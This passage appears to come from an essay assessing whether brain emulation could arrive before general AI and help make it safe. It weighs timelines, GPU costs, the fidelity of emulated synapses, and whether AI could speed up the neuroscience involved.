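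Work on emulation could also bring software minds sooner. Salamon names hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the three things emulation needs, and points out that all three would also speed up brain-like AI. The argument from partial knowledge therefore counts against this proposal, since money spent on emulation might produce an AI that used some of the brain's methods but had none of a person's values.

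Time is a greater problem, because even bringing Sandberg's median forward by a decade would move it to 2054, more than twenty years after the Metaculus date for general AI. Speeding up emulation can put it first only if AI is much slower than forecasters expect or if developers agree to stop. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. If an international pause had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty years.

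The first emulations would also be too slow and expensive to act as Salamon imagines. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain, even with the simplest neurons, would require 20,000 graphics processors. If each rented for $2 an hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. Running at human speed, it would cost 200 times as much as an expert who charges $200 an hour. The most advanced attempt Schons describes simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors at Fudan University in 2024. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed and had only about 600 synapses per neuron. Running it at a thousand times normal speed would require a 120,000-fold speedup, even without adding the missing synapses.

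Anyone who relied on an emulated person would also need to know that the copy was accurate. A small mistake in how its synapses change with experience might have no visible effect at first but gradually alter its memory or judgement. Testing for such mistakes takes as long as their effects take to appear, unless the emulation runs faster than a person. Schons is now less certain that emulation will help make AI safe, because AI is developing so quickly.

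### Emulation built by AI

Salamon also considers the opposite order, in which a partly controlled AI helps people build emulations, and the emulations then help design a more advanced AI. Emulation would not have to come before software-built AI, but this plan assumes that people can pause AI development partway.

AI already helps trace neurons and fit models, and better AI might take over the rest of the data analysis, which is a large part of the problem. The neuroscientists who gave 2125 as their median date were not asked to assume that AI could do neuroscience by mid-century, and some might have given an earlier date if they had been.

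Even if AI made analysis and design instantaneous, the laboratory work would remain. Suppose that a human emulation needs 30 more years of analysis and design, plus 10 years of growing cells, preparing tissue, imaging it and observing animals. The project would still take 10 years. AI could shorten that by designing better microscopes and running more experiments in parallel, but some steps have to follow others. Researchers would need to find out how synapses change over days and weeks, then test the result on emulated animals, and only then scan a person. Even with an AI much better than any human scientist, that sequence could easily take more than a year.

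People who hope to be uploaded may not mind if software minds come first, as long as they or their preserved brains last until uploading is possible. Emulations would then play little part in causing an intelligence explosion, because an AI that could finish the neuroscience needed for emulation could probably also do AI research, on far fewer chips than an emulated person needs.
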